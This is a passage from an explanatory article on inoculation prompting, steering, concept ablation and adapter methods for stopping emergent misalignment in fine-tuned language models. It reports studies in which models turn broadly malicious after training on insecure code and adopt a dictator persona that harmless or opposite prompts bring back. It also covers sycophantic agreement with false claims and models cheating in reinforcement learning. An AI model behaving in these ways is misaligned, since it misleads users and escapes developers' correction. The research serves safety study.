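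*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* replicated the main effect. It reports that a strong instruction lowered emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that placebo instructions helped less. But Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misaligned general answers only from 18.8% to 11.5% in their smaller model, though it worked better in their larger one.

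Removing some unwanted behaviours isn't enough to produce good answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims. A good answer has to reject the claim and give the correct result, which inoculated models rarely did on a set of problems about greatest common divisors.

### Explaining away

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by explaining away the apparent malice in the data. In explaining away, learning of one sufficient cause makes the other possible causes less likely.

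Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and leave a security flaw in every program, while the rest leave one by accident in 1% of programs. If we find a flaw in a program, the probability that its author is malicious rises from 1% to about 50%. But if the customer had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, and every programmer would have complied, the flaw is no evidence about the author and the probability stays at 1%. This matches an early finding about emergent misalignment, that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user had asked for it for educational purposes.

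During training, an instruction that makes the training answer more likely also makes the update to the model's weights smaller. The size of the update is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If the instruction raises p from 0.001 to 0.9, the update shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

Like inoculation prompting, adjusting for a measured confounder such as severity of illness introduces a second cause, so that the whole effect is not attributed to the first. But that adjustment relies on comparing equally ill patients who receive different doses. An inoculation prompt accompanies every training example, so the data cannot distinguish the prompt's effect from a general change in the model. Separating the two depends on how the model already responds to the prompt.

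Suppose that, in a small linear model, the data require a trait of strength 1, and the prompt already produces strength b before training. Fine-tuning has to supply the remaining 1 − b through two weights, one that always acts and one that acts only when the prompt is present. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights splits this amount equally between them, so a trait of strength (1 − b)/2 remains after the developer removes the prompt.

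| Prompt during training | b | Trait with the prompt | Trait without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partly effective | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fully effective | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stronger than the data | 1.4 | 1 | −0.2 |

The table is consistent with the finding that more effective prompts inoculate better. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers project suggested that the prompt may work by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training no longer strengthens the bad persona. The table's last row corresponds to this suggestion.

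Another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that prior associations matter. They first taught a Qwen model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage but used the same prompt, the model spoke German as Bob too.

The second row of the table shows that even a prompt with no relevant meaning halves the trait. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found similar effects in real models. If a fixed, arbitrary prompt accompanies all the training examples, the model may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. This can suppress wanted traits as well, which may be why Tan and colleagues' model capitalised less. Rewording the prompt for each example restored more of the wanted trait, but also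 more of the unwanted one. Some of inoculation's apparent success therefore comes from testing the model in a different context from its training.

Explaining away doesn't fit every result either. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10% before training. A prompt about loving owls prevented this increase, but so did a prompt about hating owls, which wouldn't explain a preference for them. A prompt about loving birds did not help.

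### How inoculated behaviour comes back

The linear model also predicts that the trait returns at full strength with the prompt, whatever b is. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment returned even with harmless prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then produced misaligned answers, although it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

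The researchers also inoculated the model against the dictator persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model identified itself as the dictator in 31% of answers. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the instruction was put back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

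The similarity between two prompts inside the model seems to be what matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activations were closer to those for the inoculation context, and that this similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the text alone.

An inoculation prompt also differs from a real confounder, such as a patient's severity, because it usually played no part in producing the data. Nobody told the programmer to be evil, for example. Dubiński and colleagues tested a case in which the prompt did produce the data. They told GPT-4.1 to write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. Related and opposite prompts no longer produced any misalignment, and the original instruction produced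 it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Other researchers have changed the prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the inoculation prompt on only some of the training examples and gives the others a neutral one. On average over six set-ups, models trained this way showed more of the wanted trait and less of the unwanted one than models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example. However, when the unwanted trait was poetic style, they showed more of it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) builds its prompts around an invented token that stands for a quarantined environment. The rate of misbehaviour was 0.21 under the default prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

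### Steering and concept ablation

Developers can also intervene on the model's internal activations during training. For steering, they first let the model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and under a "helpful" one. The difference between the average activations gives a direction e, known as a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they replace the activations h at one layer by

- h + αe

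and they stop doing this when the model goes into use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the added vector relieves the model of the need to move in that direction to fit the data. Steering therefore works much like an inoculation prompt, but without any text that a user could repeat.

In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, steering reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 0.8%, the lowest rate of any method. It also reduced the trained behaviour from 35.7% to 22.8%. The model kept nearly all of the trained behaviour on insecure code, but on legal advice the rate dropped from 22.7% to 3.9%.

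Steering did the most damage in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers instead of from example answers. On school mathematics, this training normally raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a weak persona vector, accuracy did not improve, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. A model steered with an "evil" vector presumably produces few good answers to learn from. Inoculation prompting and mixing in ordinary examples did no harm in this test.

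Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, does the reverse. It removes an unwanted direction from the activations during training, so that the model cannot use it to fit the data. For a direction d of length 1, the activations become

- h − (h·d)d

The developer finds candidate directions with principal components or with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, and then has to judge which of them represent the unwanted concept. The developer ablates these directions only during fine-tuning. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

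CAFT requires access to the weights, and researchers must interpret each new model separately. On average, it gave a worse trade-off than inoculation prompting or steering in Riché and colleagues' nine set-ups. CAFT and steering also both rely on a stable direction that represents the unwanted trait, but *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures.

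Riché and colleagues propose to supply the unwanted trait through a LoRA adapter. They train this adapter on examples of the trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the first adapter, which should also remove whatever the model learned to do only when it was attached. A random adapter of the same size had no effect, so the method depends on the trait itself.

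The method also works for abilities that no prompt can bring out. The researchers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know. A prompt could not inoculate against the cipher, but with the frozen addition the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. In three set-ups, harmless prompts triggered the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting, but the researchers found no such triggers after using the basic version of the new method. That version also retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting, and the uncertainty across set-ups is too large to say how much better the method is overall.

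### Whether these methods are causal regularisation

None of these papers presents its method as causal regularisation. Kaczér and colleagues call theirs regularisation, and Mai and Kaczér refer to spurious correlations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest. It gives a causal account in which emergent misalignment is a hidden factor that correlates with the task in the fine-tuning data, and it uses a method that searches for this factor without labels. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method removed all the misalignment and retained 98% of task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

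The comparison with causal regularisation is incomplete because a causal error is defined by what an experiment would show. An experiment could show that a regression's estimate, a + g, is wrong. Whether a model that has learned archaic bird names should also describe the telegraph as a recent invention depends on what the developer wants, and no experiment on birds or speakers could settle it. The developer can, however, question the model on other subjects and use its answers to choose the penalty.

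Those questions are only useful if they cover the unwanted change. Betley and colleagues expect that inoculation would help with data sets like the bird names, though they did not test it. They point out that the developer must know which generalisation to avoid, which they expect to be difficult in practice. A prompt about malice, for example, would hardly account for 19th-century bird names. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, similarly points out that the specific prompts that worked best in that paper require the developer to know how the model will cheat. However, Anthropic has had good results with general prompts in reinforcement learning.

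Steering and CAFT need the same foresight, because someone has to pick the direction. A KL penalty on other subjects requires less foresight. A developer who had never thought of the 19th century could still penalise changes in the model's answers about geography and inventions, knowing only that those answers should stay the same.
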